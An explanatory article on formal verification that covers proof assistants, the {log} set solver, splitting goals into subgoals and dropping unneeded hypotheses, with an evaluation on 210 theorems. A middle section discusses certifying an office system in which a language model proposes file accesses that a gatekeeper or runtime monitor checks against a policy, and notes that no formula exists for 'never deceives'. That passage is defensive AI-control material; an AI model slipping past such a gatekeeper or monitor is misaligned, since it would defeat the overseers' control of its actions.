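# Splitting proofs into subgoals that a solver can discharge, and what this can certify about AI systems

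## Proof assistants, solvers and the question of certifying a learned model

Formal verification means proving, in a logic that a machine can check, that a theorem is true or that a computer system has some stated property. It mostly relies on two kinds of program, proof assistants and solvers. In a proof assistant, a person builds the proof step by step while the machine checks each step; Rocq, Isabelle and Lean are the best known. A solver takes a formula and determines, without human help, whether any values of its variables make it true. Solvers can settle small problems in seconds but run for hours on a slightly larger one, so people combine the two kinds of program, splitting a theorem in the proof assistant until each piece is small enough for the solver. Cristiá, Katz and Rossi (2021), in *Proof Automation in the Theory of Finite Sets*, tried this on theorems about finite sets and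 relations, and found that many that were too hard for their solver could be split into a few pieces that it could prove.

A trained network is a long list of numbers, and nobody knows how to read those numbers as definitions from which a proof could start. Using the same arrangement to certify a system that contains a learned model, such as an office program that lets a language model open files, would therefore require a proof that leaves out the model's internals. Whether such a proof is worth having depends on what "certify" means and on how the underlying proof tools work.

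Rocq is the program called Coq in older papers. The Coq Development Team (2024) renamed it after Rocquencourt, where it began, and the release of Rocq Prover (2025) version 9.0 on 12 March 2025 completed the change.

### One small goal, from statement to kernel

Rocq Prover's *Basic proof writing* describes work in a proof assistant as a dialogue. To prove that the overlap of two sets lies inside the first of them (A ∩ B ⊆ A), for example, the user enters tactics, which are commands that each carry out a step of the proof, and the assistant displays the goals still open. Each goal consists of a conclusion, which is the statement to prove, and a list of hypotheses, which the user may assume while proving it.

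By definition, A ∩ B ⊆ A means that every x in A ∩ B is also in A. So the user begins with a tactic that picks an arbitrary x and moves "x is in A ∩ B" up among the hypotheses. The screen then looks roughly like this, with the conclusion under the line:

```
A, B : finite sets
x    : an element
H    : x ∈ A ∩ B
------------------
x ∈ A
```

Another tactic unfolds the meaning of ∩ and breaks H into two hypotheses, x ∈ A and x ∈ B. Now the conclusion stands among the hypotheses word for word. The tactic `assumption` searches the list for a match, finds it, and discharges the goal: nothing remains to prove. (The hypothesis x ∈ B played no part, and the user could have dropped it, which matters little here and a great deal to a solver.)

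A goal can also split into two subgoals. To show C ⊆ A ∩ B, one assumes x ∈ C and must then show both x ∈ A and x ∈ B. The tactic `split` replaces this goal with one subgoal for each membership. The Rocq Prover manual calls this backward reasoning, because the user moves from the conclusion to statements that would suffice to prove it.

Rocq uses the list of tactics to build a proof term, an expression in a typed language in which a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. For A ∩ B ⊆ A, the term is a function that takes x and a pair of proofs, one that x is in A and one that x is in B, and returns the first proof. When the user enters the closing command `Qed`, the kernel, the proof assistant's small core program, checks that the term is well-typed and that its type is the theorem as stated. According to the Rocq Prover manual, a term very rarely fails this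 check, and a failure generally points to a bug in a tactic or the misuse of an unsafe one. Rocq separates tactics from the kernel so that a correct kernel will reject a wrong proof even if it comes from a tactic with thousands of lines of complex, faulty code.

Kernels have had faults too. Rocq Prover's *Rocq Changelog* for version 9.1 lists a fix to a faulty check that had led to inconsistencies, and in an inconsistent logic everything is provable. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found a bug that let a malicious program get Lean's kernel to accept a proof of a falsehood, and therefore of any theorem. Lean (2026) announced the bug along with its repair. The usual defence is to check proofs with a second, independently written kernel. Lean (2026) hosts several, on the reasoning that a disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. One of them, nanoda, did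 not share the July bug but had a different one, and Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both. Every proof therefore depends on a trusted base, which is all the software and assumptions that must be right for the proof to mean what it should.

A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, so it cannot detect when that statement differs from what somebody meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, contains a two-line formula that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. This mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more likely to mislead. OpenAI published 290 theorems with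 Lean code in October 2026, and by the post's count, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not promised that it would, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did. Anyone who reads that a security policy "has been verified" can make the same mistake if they don't read the formula.

### Why "the negation has no solution" is a proof

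A solver proves A ∩ B ⊆ A by ruling out counterexamples. The theorem covers every choice of A and B, so it is false only if some A, B and x exist with x in A ∩ B but not in A. The user writes this condition as a formula, which is the negation of the theorem, and asks the solver for a solution. Membership in A ∩ B implies that x is in A, which contradicts the other half of the formula, so the solver returns *false*. This means that no counterexample exists and the theorem is true.

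Cristiá and colleagues prove theorems this way with the solver {log} (pronounced "setlog"). To prove that intersection is commutative, they enter a formula in which C is A ∩ B, D is B ∩ A, and C differs from D. {log} returns *false*, meaning that the formula has no solutions. The negation of the mistaken theorem A ⊆ A ∩ B does have solutions, such as A = {1} with B empty. Each solution is a counterexample that the user can inspect, whereas a stuck proof in a proof assistant seldom yields anything so definite.

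The argument works only if the solver has ruled out every possibility. There are infinitely many finite sets, so {log} cannot try them one by one. Instead, it repeatedly rewrites the formula into simpler formulas that together have the same solutions, until it reaches either *false* or a formula with an obvious solution. Its sets are always finite, so its proofs establish results only for finite sets. For example, a function from a finite set to itself that never sends two elements to the same place must hit every element. This can fail for infinite sets. On the natural numbers, n ↦ n + 1 never sends two numbers to the same place, yet it never hits 0.

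A decision procedure for a class of formulas is an algorithm that always ends with the right yes or no for every formula in that class. {log} cannot be one for its whole language, because the theory of finite relations is undecidable. On some theorems it never terminates, or runs for longer than anyone will wait, and the user has to split the proof into subgoals.

### Relations and invariants on one table

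Most of the theorems that matter for security models concern sets of pairs. A small office is enough to define the terms.

| User | File the user may open | Server that holds the file |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | payroll | North |
| Ana | minutes | South |
| Ben | minutes | South |

A finite set is one whose elements a person could list completely, such as {Ana, Ben}. A finite relation is a finite set of ordered pairs. The left and middle columns give the relation *opens*, with the pairs (Ana, payroll), (Ana, minutes) and (Ben, minutes). The middle and right columns give *stored*, which has only two pairs, (payroll, North) and (minutes, South), because repeated elements of a set count once.

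The domain of a relation is the set of its first elements and the range is the set of its second elements, so *opens* has domain {Ana, Ben} and range {payroll, minutes}. A relation is a partial function if no first element is paired with two different second elements. *Stored* is a partial function because each file is on a single server, and it would still be one if some file were on no server. *Opens* is not a partial function, because Ana may open two files.

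Composition joins two relations through a shared element. The pair (x, z) belongs to *opens* ∘ *stored* when some y exists with (x, y) in *opens* and (y, z) in *stored*. On the table, this amounts to covering the middle column, which leaves (Ana, North), (Ana, South) and (Ben, South). These pairs match each user with the servers that user can reach. Cristiá and colleagues write composition in this left-to-right order, the reverse of the usual order for functions.

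This small vocabulary corresponds roughly to the first-order, finite-set part of Alloy, B and Z, three notations engineers use to specify software. Many programs handle only finite data anyway.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must never do. For example, the office might require that only members of the personnel department open the payroll file. If *hr* is the set of those members, then every user u with (u, payroll) in *opens* must belong to *hr*. If this condition holds at the start and every operation of the system preserves it, it is an invariant and holds after any number of operations in any order.

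The claim that an operation preserves the rule is itself a formula that someone has to prove. Such a formula, generated from the system and its specification, is called a verification condition. If it is true, the system meets one requirement. For example, an operation might grant user u access to file f after checking that f is not payroll or that u is in *hr*. The verification condition is that if *opens* satisfied the rule before, it still does after the pair (u, f) is added. The proof splits into two cases. Pairs already in *opens* satisfy the rule by assumption, and the new pair satisfies it because of the check. If an operation instead removes a person from *hr* and changes nothing else, its verification condition is false. In the solver's counterexample, Ana moves to another department and can still read the payroll.

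### A model with no weights in sight

Now suppose the office adds a language model that reads messages and proposes to open files on behalf of users. Viewed from outside, the model is a relation that pairs each message with every proposal the model might produce in reply. A relation fits better than a function because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one message can lead to several replies. The relation records which replies are possible but not how likely they are. If messages and replies have a maximum length, the relation is finite, but it is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of a hundred pieces. A proof doesn't need the relation written out because it can refer to it by name.

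Let B be the set of pairs (user, file) that the model proposes to open, and let A be the pairs in *opens*. Suppose a gatekeeper program carries out a proposal only if it is in A. The pairs actually opened are then A ∩ B, and they are all permitted if A ∩ B ⊆ A, which is the small theorem from before. Because the theorem holds for every B, it applies to a model of any size, trained by any method, and the proof does not use the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

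The theorem is easy to prove because it assumes nothing about the model, but for the same reason it guarantees little about the model's behaviour. A model stays inside A even if it opens one of Ana's files under her name at a stranger's request, or opens the right file and summarises it wrongly.

Often a system meets its requirements only if the model satisfies some condition. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) prove in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that a car steered by a neural network never leaves a straight road, however long it drives, provided that the cross-wind never changes by more than a fixed amount from one time step to the next and that the sensor errors stay within a fixed limit. Such a requirement on the whole system is called a system property, Φ. Their proof works only if the network's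 output satisfies a certain inequality for all sensor readings in a certain range. This inequality is the component specification, ψ, a condition on the model that implies Φ when combined with the rest of the system.

In the Rocq version of the proof, the network is an opaque function. Rocq receives the function's name, the dimensions of its inputs and outputs, and an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that the function satisfies ψ. The justification for the axiom comes from a neural network verifier outside Rocq, a solver that takes the trained network and either proves ψ or finds an input that violates it. This enlarges the trusted base, which now includes the verifier's answer and the compiler for Vehicle, the language in which the researchers write ψ once for all their tools.

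Two obstacles make it hard to avoid the axiom by putting the whole network into the proof assistant. The first is size. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers could handle up to millions. The second is that proof assistants are good at breaking a system into meaningful pieces, and a network can't be broken up that way.

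### Three meanings of "certified"

A company that announces a certified AI system could have proved any of these:

1. The policy has a stated property. Under the office's rules, for example, nobody outside personnel can open the payroll file. No model occurs in the claim.
2. The system around the model obeys the policy. Whatever the model proposes, or provided that it meets some stated condition, the software does only what the policy permits.
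3. The model itself behaves as required. For every input in a stated range, its output meets a stated condition.

None of these claims implies the others. A proved policy doesn't protect the files if the software has a second route to them that skips the check, and software that follows its policy exactly will still carry out a bad one. A proved condition on the model can also be useless. A proof that the car's network never outputs a number above ten may be sound without ensuring that the car stays on the road. Proving something about the model's own behaviour also requires someone to write the condition down formally. For the car, it is an inequality between a few numbers. Many people would like a proof that a language model never deceives its users, but nobody has a formula for that condition.

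Whether splitting proofs can certify a system whose model stays unformalised depends on the step from Φ to ψ. Once a proof has reduced the system property Φ to a condition ψ on the model, someone must still prove that condition, test it, or enforce it while the system runs. Splitting a proof, discharging the pieces with a solver, and checking the solver's answers are all easiest to learn on theorems with no model in them. The method then extends to the verification conditions of whole systems, and language models can suggest where to split. A model enters the theorem itself only after that, as a name with a condition attached, as a trained network for which a verifier must prove the condition, and as an agent whose every action a monitor checks against a policy.

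## Splitting a goal and dropping the hypotheses it does not need

Suppose the office has two printer directories, g and h, and each lists one printer for every department. A staff list, f, gives one department for each employee, and every department has at least one employee. If each employee arrives at the same printer through either directory, the directories must be identical. The general version is theorem T1, the main example in the work of Cristiá and colleagues. For any finite sets A, B and C, if f is a function from A to B whose range is all of B, g and h are functions from B to C, and f ∘ g = f ∘ h, then g = h. (As before, f ∘ g means first f, then g.)

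A mathematics student could prove T1 in five lines. {log} takes a long time on it without help, though Cristiá and colleagues don't say how long. Once a person splits the theorem in two and drops some hypotheses, {log} needs a few seconds.

### Proving g ⊆ h by hand

Two sets are equal when each contains the other, so it is enough to prove g ⊆ h and h ⊆ g. To prove g ⊆ h, we take any pair (b, c) in g and must show that it is also in h.

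1. The element b is in the domain of g, which is B.
2. The range of f is also B, so f contains a pair (a, b) for some a.
3. Since (a, b) is in f and (b, c) is in g, the pair (a, c) is in f ∘ g.
4. Because f ∘ g = f ∘ h, the pair (a, c) is in f ∘ h too. So there is some b′ with (a, b′) in f and (b′, c) in h.
5. As a partial function, f pairs a with only one element, so b′ = b. Hence (b, c) is in h.

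In the office, g lists c as the printer for department b, and a works in that department. Employee a also gets c through h and belongs to only one department, so h must list c for b too.

{log} has no single symbol for "a function from A to B", so the user states this as three hypotheses: f is a partial function, its domain is A, and f ⊆ A × B, where A × B is the set of all pairs with first element in A and second element in B. The table shows which hypotheses of T1 the argument used and which ones the user kept when calling {log} on g ⊆ h.

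| Hypothesis | Used above | Kept for {log} |
|---|---|---|
| dom g = B | step 1 | yes |
| ran f = B | step 2 | yes |
| f ∘ g = f ∘ h | step 4 | yes |
| f is a partial function | step 5 | yes |
| g is a partial function | no | yes |
| h is a partial function | no | yes |
| dom h = B | no | no |
| dom f = A | no | no |
| f ⊆ A × B | no | no |
| g ⊆ B × C | no | no |
| h ⊆ B × C | no | no |

{log} finished in seconds even though the user left in two hypotheses that the proof doesn't use. So the user only has to remove enough hypotheses, not find the smallest set. The proof never uses the fact that g and h are functions, so T1 also holds for any two relations with domain B. The proof of h ⊆ g is the same with g and h exchanged, so it needs dom h = B but not dom g = B.

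Splitting the goal did not by itself save time. According to Cristiá and colleagues, calling {log} on g ⊆ h with all the hypotheses in place would take as long as calling it on the whole of T1, because the two problems are essentially the same. This is plausible, since any counterexample to g = h has a pair that is in one relation but not the other, so the unsplit problem already contains both cases.

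Splitting the goal makes more hypotheses superfluous. T1 as a whole needs both dom g = B and dom h = B, while each inclusion needs only one of them. Neither inclusion needs the other four hypotheses that the user dropped, so the user could have dropped them without splitting. Cristiá and colleagues report no time for that variant, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain on T1 came from the split and how much from dropping those four.

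A human reader can easily ignore a useless hypothesis, but it can keep {log} from finishing a proof. Some of {log}'s rewriting rules replace one hypothesis with several alternatives. For instance, an element of a union may come from the left set, the right set or both. {log} has to refute every alternative, including those that arise from hypotheses irrelevant to the conclusion, and it may never stop on some of them. Users of proof assistants normally like to have as many facts available as possible, but here they have to learn to drop the hypotheses a proof will not need before they have seen the proof.

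### The commands as inference rules

Cristiá and colleagues ran this proof in {log}-ITP, a prototype proof assistant of just over 500 lines of Prolog. They wrote it to test one idea and warn readers not to compare it with general systems such as Coq or Isabelle. A goal has the form Γ ⊢ Δ, meaning that the conclusion Δ follows from the hypotheses Γ. Each command replaces the current goal with subgoals. The rule behind a command is sound if the goal is true whenever all its subgoals are true.

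| Command | Goal | Subgoals that replace it |
|---|---|---|
| `assume(φ)` | Γ ⊢ Δ | Γ, φ ⊢ Δ and Γ ⊢ φ |
| `cases` | Γ ⊢ φ ∧ ξ | Γ ⊢ φ and Γ ⊢ ξ |
| `drop(φ)` | Γ, φ ⊢ Δ | Γ ⊢ Δ |
| `define(π)` | Γ ⊢ Δ | Γ, π(…, n) ⊢ Δ, where n is a new name |
| `rewrite` | Γ ⊢ π | one for each part of the definition of π |
| `prove` | Γ ⊢ Δ | none, if {log} proves that Γ implies Δ |

Logicians call `assume` the cut rule, and mathematicians use it whenever they prove a lemma on the way to a theorem. If Γ implies φ, and Γ together with φ implies Δ, then Γ implies Δ. The user gains φ as a hypothesis but must prove it from Γ as an extra subgoal. The `cases` rule is also sound, because "φ and ξ" is true when both φ and ξ are true.

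`drop` is the rule of weakening. If Δ holds in every situation where Γ holds, it also holds in every situation where both Γ and φ hold. The rule covers only whole hypotheses, and removing part of one can be unsound. *AltGr-Ergo, a Graphical User Interface for the SMT Solver Alt-Ergo* (2017) describes a program that lets users deactivate a formula, or part of one, by double-clicking on it. If a user deletes the second half of the hypothesis "x ∈ A or x ∈ B", the hypothesis becomes stronger, and a proof that relies on it does not establish the original goal. AltGr-Ergo allows such deletions as experiments but does not let users save a session that contains one.

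`define` is needed because {log}'s language has no expression for "the converse of R", the relation formed by swapping the two elements of every pair in R. It has only the statement inv(R, S), which is true when S is the converse of R. A user who wants to assume something about the converse must first name it, which `define(inv(R, S))` does by adding inv(R, S) to the hypotheses. This is sound because every relation has a converse, so some S satisfies inv(R, S). The command also works for unions, compositions and identity relations, because these also always exist. The name must be new, because if S already stood for some other relation, the added hypothesis could be false, and anything follows from a false hypothesis.

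`rewrite` makes {log} apply one of its rules to the conclusion. For example, if the goal is that f is a partial function, {log} unfolds it into two statements: every element of f is a pair, and for all x, y and z, if (x, y) and (x, z) are in f then y = z. The command then makes a subgoal of each, fixes arbitrary values for the variables, and moves the "if" part into the hypotheses. The step is sound because the unfolded definition is equivalent to the original and anything proved for arbitrary values holds for all values. In T1, `rewrite` turns g = h into g ⊆ h and h ⊆ g.

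The remaining rule, `prove`, calls {log} on the negation of the subgoal and discharges the subgoal if the answer is *false*. If {log} finds a counterexample, the user can inspect it with `counterex`. If {log} runs too long, the user can interrupt it. In either case, the proof stays unchanged. `prove` is the only rule whose soundness doesn't follow from elementary logic, because it depends on {log}'s answer being correct.

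The complete proof of T1 is five commands long: `rewrite`, and then `drop` and `prove` for each inclusion.

### Dropping too much

A proof from fewer hypotheses also proves the original goal, but a true goal may no longer be provable without one of its hypotheses. Suppose the user also drops ran f = B from the goal g ⊆ h. The remaining hypotheses allow f and h to be empty while g = {(b, c)} and B = {b}. Both compositions are then empty and therefore equal, but g is not contained in h. In the office example, this is a department with no employees that appears in one directory but not the other.

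The user can check this counterexample against the dropped hypotheses. It violates both ran f = B, since the range of f is empty and B is not, and dom h = B. Restoring dom h = B would rule out this counterexample, but another would remain, with h = {(b, d)} for some d different from c. A hypothesis that the counterexample violates is therefore a good candidate for restoring, but restoring it may not be enough. If the counterexample satisfies all the dropped hypotheses, the original theorem is false.

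Cristiá, Capozucca and Rossi (2025), in *{log}*, later reversed the procedure, starting with too few hypotheses and adding to them. Their program generates the verification conditions for a system with several invariants. To prove that an operation preserves one invariant, one may normally assume that all of them held beforehand. The program initially assumes only the invariant in question, then uses counterexamples to find which others are necessary.

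One example is a birthday book, which stores a set of known names and a relation from names to dates. One condition is that adding a new name with a date keeps the relation a partial function. {log} rejects this condition with a counterexample in which the set of known names is empty but the relation already holds a date for the new name, so the addition gives that name two dates. This state violates another invariant, that the domain of the relation is exactly the set of known names. Once the user adds this invariant as a hypothesis, {log} proves the condition immediately. The `findh` command automates the search for such hypotheses by finding invariants that the stored counterexample contradicts. In a model of a security policy that separates the files of competing companies, 30 of 35 conditions needed no extra hypotheses, and the other five needed twelve in total.

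Surplus hypotheses also cause trouble outside {log}. Tools that verify ordinary programs mostly rely on SMT solvers, which handle formulas that mix logic with arithmetic and data structures, and a single query often contains thousands of assertions. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) compared whole queries with the assertions the solver had used, and found that typically 96 to 99 per cent of the assertions were irrelevant. They also looked at 545 unstable queries, whose proofs could fail after a change as trivial as renaming a variable. Cutting these queries down to the relevant assertions made 78 per cent of them stable.

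With an SMT solver, though, removing a fact that has no logical bearing on the goal can break the proof. *Accelerating Automated Program Verifiers by Automatic Proof Localization* (Gopinathan, Spiliopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that joins two non-empty sequences. The goal, that the result is non-empty, follows from the axiom that a joined sequence is non-empty exactly when at least one of its parts is. But an SMT solver applies a general axiom only when it finds terms that match a pattern, called the axiom's trigger. If this axiom's trigger involves the lengths of the sequences, the solver initially has no terms to match, because the goal doesn't mention lengths. It may still succeed if it first applies another axiom, that non-empty sequences have length at least 1, which introduces the missing terms. The paper calls such helpers "lurking axioms". Removing one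 makes the proof fail even though the goal still follows from the remaining facts, so there is no real counterexample to explain the failure.

Their tool therefore records both the axioms that a successful proof used and the lurking ones, and switches off the rest when the verifier runs again. Some runs became 100 to 1,000 times faster on files that had taken more than a minute. Whole projects sped up less. The total time for Cedar, a language for writing access rules, fell from 967 seconds to 349, while a cryptographic library from Amazon Web Services did not get faster, perhaps because its developers had already tuned it by hand. The method also needs a successful proof to start from, so it would not have helped someone stuck on T1.

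Dropping hypotheses sometimes brings even smaller gains. SPARK is a toolset for verifying programs in the language Ada. Its `Assert_And_Cut` instruction combines a cut with a weakening: the tool proves a stated property of a block of code, then discards all other information about the block. If the block sets X to 0 and the property is X ≥ 0, later proofs can use X ≥ 0 but not X = 0. Dross, Huguet and Kanig (2026), in *Managing the Proof Context in SPARK*, tested several automatic and manual ways of removing context. In one program with 4,494 verification conditions, hiding the internals of other packages let the solver Z3 prove 57 more conditions, but made hardly any difference to the solver CVC5 on the harder ones. Automatic pruning also helped most with easy conditions. Dross and colleagues suggest that difficult proofs use more of their context, so less of it can be removed.

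### The evaluation on 210 theorems

T1 is only one theorem, and Cristiá and colleagues could have picked it because it splits neatly. To see how far the approach extends, they proved 210 theorems in both {log}-ITP and Coq. They took 21, including T1, from TPTP, a public collection of test problems for automatic provers, and 189 from finset, a Coq library about finite sets.

| | 21 TPTP theorems | 189 finset lemmas |
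|---|---|---|
| Proved by {log} with no splitting | 0 | 183 |
| Commands in Coq | 690 | 223 |
| Commands in {log}-ITP | 219 | 195 |
| of which other than `prove` | 146 | 6 |
| Average computing time in {log}-ITP | 2.6 s | 1 s |

The 21 proofs took about ten person-hours in Coq and about one in {log}-ITP. The {log}-ITP proofs averaged ten commands each, three or four of which were calls to `prove`, so most were longer than the proof of T1 and still required a person to make several decisions. The command counts probably understate the difference in size, because Cristiá and colleagues counted each line as one command and the Coq lines contained more. The Coq proofs totaled 35,014 characters and the {log}-ITP proofs 3,662.

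The first row shows zero because Cristiá and colleagues chose theorems that {log} had failed to prove or had taken very long to prove. They did so deliberately, to make the test harder for their own prototype. The 21 theorems are also the only such cases in the two TPTP collections they came from, which answers the worry about hand-picked examples. {log} quickly proves every other problem in those collections that its language can express. Splitting the goals and dropping unneeded hypotheses resolved all 21.

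The difference in time, ten hours against one, is weaker evidence. One author, experienced with the Coq library, did all the Coq proofs and another did all those in {log}-ITP, so the difference may reflect the people as well as the tools, and both had an interest in the result. The finset library also had no definitions of composition, converse or partial function, so the Coq user had to add them, and proved 21 helper lemmas before starting on the theorems. Some of these lemmas were basic facts, such as when a pair belongs to a composition, which a mature library of relations would already contain. Part of the time saved therefore comes from {log}'s built-in support for relations, and a better Coq library might have narrowed the gap without any solver.

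The finset lemmas take about as many commands in Coq as in {log}-ITP, because the library's designers arranged it so that most of these proofs take about one line. But the proofs take less thought in {log}-ITP, where the user typed the same command, `prove`, 183 times instead of finding the right line for each lemma, as a Coq user must. The 97 per cent success rate applies only to lemmas that {log} could express. Another 147 lemmas in the library use operations that {log}'s language lacked, such as forming the set of all subsets of a set. Counting those, {log} proved 183 of 336 lemmas unaided, or 54 per cent.

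### CoqHammer and the helper lemma

By 2021, Coq users had a general tool for automating proofs, CoqHammer. It picks lemmas that look relevant from all those available at that point in a development, and translates them and the goal into a simpler logic for external provers. If a prover succeeds, CoqHammer uses the result to rebuild a proof inside Coq, which the kernel checks. CoqHammer is not specialized to any subject, but it never performs induction, and it depends on someone having proved the right lemmas.

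On T1, Cristiá and colleagues split the goal by hand into the two inclusions and called CoqHammer on each. It proved both, but only because they had already proved a helper lemma, auxT, which states that the hypotheses of T1 imply g ⊆ h. This lemma is one of the two subgoals, and swapping g and h gives the other, so CoqHammer had little to do beyond matching each subgoal to the lemma. It could not prove auxT, so a person wrote that proof in about twenty lines of Coq, using the same element-by-element argument as above. The Coq proof discards the same hypotheses, with underscores in place of the names of unused facts. In {log}-ITP, one `drop` and one `prove` replace all of this.

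The comparison may be a little unfair to CoqHammer. According to its documentation, it does poorly on problems that rely heavily on boolean reflection, a style in which statements are programs that compute true or false. Cristiá and colleagues built their version of T1 on the finset library, which uses this style. They don't report trying CoqHammer on a plainer version, so its failure on auxT could be partly due to how they stated the theorem.

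With a good split, CoqHammer can do much more than match a lemma. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a lemma about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The degree of a node is the number of its neighbours. Suppose the largest degree in a graph is n, and two different nodes v and x, which are not neighbours, both have degree n. If x is removed, the largest degree is still n, because no degree can rise and v loses no neighbour. CoqHammer fails on this lemma on its own, and the human proof has more than 25 steps. The paper's system, in which a language model proposes the splits, starts much as T1 does, by replacing an equality between two numbers with two inequalities, one in each direction. It then keeps splitting until it has a tree of twelve goals. The goals at the ends of the branches involve only one or two definitions each, and CoqHammer or a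 simple induction discharges them.

CoqHammer and {log} fail for different reasons, so Cristiá and colleagues suggest using `drop` and `prove` for auxT and CoqHammer for the rest of T1. The obstacle is that CoqHammer rebuilds a proof for Coq's kernel to check, whereas {log}-ITP closes the subgoal on {log}'s answer alone.

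## Solving subgoals about finite sets and relations, and checking the answers

Because no kernel checks {log}'s answer, the user relies on {log} to have excluded every possible counterexample.

### Searching up to a fixed size

A set of n elements has n² ordered pairs. A relation on the set contains or omits each pair, so there are 2^(n²) relations. Five elements give 2²⁵, about 33.6 million, which a computer can check in seconds. Ten elements give 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Theorem T1 involves three relations, so even with five elements in each set there are 2⁷⁵ combinations, about 4 × 10²². If a search did finish, it would settle the theorem only for sets of that size.

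To use the analyzer for the specification notation Alloy, the user chooses a scope, an upper limit on the number of elements in each basic set, such as three users and three files. The analyzer creates a yes-or-no variable for each possible pair, turns the negated theorem into a formula about these variables, and passes it to a SAT solver, which handles formulas built only from such variables. A relation on ten elements needs just 100 variables, and the solver doesn't have to try relations one by one, because a single deduction can exclude an enormous number of combinations. Any solution is a counterexample to the theorem. If there is no solution, the theorem holds up to the scope, but a larger counterexample may exist. For example, the false claim that no set has more than 60 elements passes every search up to 60. Alloy 6 can cover runs of a system of any length, but as Cristiá and colleagues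 point out, it still limits the size of the sets.

Meng, Reynolds and colleagues (2017) tested such a search in *Relational Constraint Solving in SMT*. They ran the Alloy Analyzer on a series of models with one property each, starting with a scope of one and raising it by one until the analyzer found a counterexample or ran out of time (300 seconds) or memory. At least one of the tools they tried proved or refuted each of 27 properties in their first set of models. The analyzer found counterexamples to 16 of these, 13 of which needed no more than four elements per set. The other 11 properties were true, but the analyzer could not prove them. For a model named "birthday", it ruled out counterexamples with up to 53 elements before reaching the time or memory limit. The SMT solver CVC4 proved the same property for every finite size in under half a second.

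CVC4 was worse than the analyzer at finding counterexamples. It took 156 seconds to find one in a railway model that the analyzer found in less than a second, and it missed two of the 16. A bounded search is therefore a good way to find mistakes in a draft policy, but a proof needs a method that covers every size.

### How {log} works through a formula

{log} names only the elements it needs and leaves the rest of each set open. It can write a set as {t} ∪ C, where C is any finite set, so one expression stands for all the finite sets that contain t. Given the negation of a theorem, {log} proceeds as Cristiá and colleagues describe:

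1. It works out which variables stand for sets and which for relations.
2. It rewrites each constraint into simpler ones. Some rules replace a constraint with several alternatives, and {log} follows each of them separately.
3. It turns an alternative into *false* if it contains a contradiction, such as x ∈ ∅.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. If every alternative has become *false*, it returns *false*. Otherwise it returns the alternatives that remain.

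In 2021 {log} had about 175 rewriting rules. *Rewrite Rules for a Solver for Sets, Binary Relations and Integer Intervals* (Cristiá and Rossi, 2022) presents them in compact form. Some rules create no alternatives. For example, if S is the converse of R and contains the pair (y, x), then R contains (x, y), and the rest of S is the converse of the rest of R.

The rule for unions does create alternatives. Suppose A ∪ B = {t} ∪ C. The element t may also occur in C, so {log} first writes the right-hand side as {t} ∪ N, where N does not contain t. It then distinguishes three cases:

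| Where t is | Constraints that replace A ∪ B = {t} ∪ C |
|---|---|
| in A only | A = {t} ∪ N₁ and N₁ ∪ B = N |
| in B only | B = {t} ∪ N₁ and A ∪ N₁ = N |
| in both | A = {t} ∪ N₁, B = {t} ∪ N₂ and N₁ ∪ N₂ = N |

Each case leaves {log} a smaller union to work on, without t. The new names N, N₁ and N₂ stand for finite sets of any size, so these three lines cover every possible A and B.

Rossi and Cristiá, in *{log} User's Manual*, use {log} to prove that union is commutative. The negated theorem consists of A ∪ B = C and B ∪ A ≠ C, and the inequality means that some x belongs to one side but not to the other. In outline, there are two possibilities:

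- x is in C but in neither A nor B. Then C has the form {x} ∪ C′, and the rule above puts x in A, in B or in both. All three cases contradict the assumption.
- x is in A or in B but not in C. This contradicts A ∪ B = C.

No case survives, so {log} reports that the formula has no solution, and union is commutative for all finite sets.

If a formula has solutions, {log} returns a description of all of them. For example, Rossi and Cristiá ask for the relations R whose domain is {a}. The answer is R = {(a, Y)} ∪ S, where Y can be anything, (a, Y) is not in S, and {(a, a)} ∘ S = S. The last condition means that every pair in S begins with a, because composing {(a, a)} with S keeps exactly the pairs of S that begin with a. This answer describes infinitely many relations, and setting S = ∅ gives a concrete one, {(a, Y)}.

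Developers of {log} have proved that whenever the loop ends, the result has the same solutions as the original formula and is *false* exactly when there are none. But the loop may run forever, or take very long to end. {log} needs only one surviving alternative to produce a counterexample, but it must refute every alternative to produce a proof. According to Cristiá and colleagues, {log} generally takes polynomial time if a solution exists and exponential time if none does.

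The number of cases can grow quickly even in small formulas. {X} ∪ A = {6, 7, 8} has six solutions, because X can be any of the three numbers and A may or may not contain X. With a second unknown element, {X, Y} ∪ A = {6, 7, 8} has 30. If a proof has to place ten elements in a union and each splits three ways, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases. By default {log} produces six cases per element instead of three, since t may or may not already be in C, and 6¹⁰ is about 60 million.

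An option reduces the six cases to two, t ∈ A and t ∈ B. These overlap when t is in both sets, but the proof is still valid because they cover every possibility. With ten elements, there are then 1,024 cases. Other options change the order in which {log} processes constraints, or how it treats equality. It is hard to predict which options will help, so {log} can also run many combinations in parallel and stop when one finishes. In the experience of Cristiá and colleagues, for every true verification condition, at least one combination has found a proof in a reasonable time.

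### Where {log} is certain to stop

{log} is a decision procedure for several classes of formulas. The table gives a slightly simplified version of the limits that Cristiá and colleagues describe.

| Subject of the formula | When {log} is certain to stop with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Sets, including sets of sets, with union, intersection, difference, membership and equality | Always |
| Sizes of sets | If sizes occur only in linear arithmetic, such as m + 2n ≤ 7, and the formula has no relations, comprehensions or quantifiers |
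| Intervals of integers from m to n | Under the same conditions as sizes |
| Comprehensions, {x ∈ A : φ(x)} | If {log} can decide φ |
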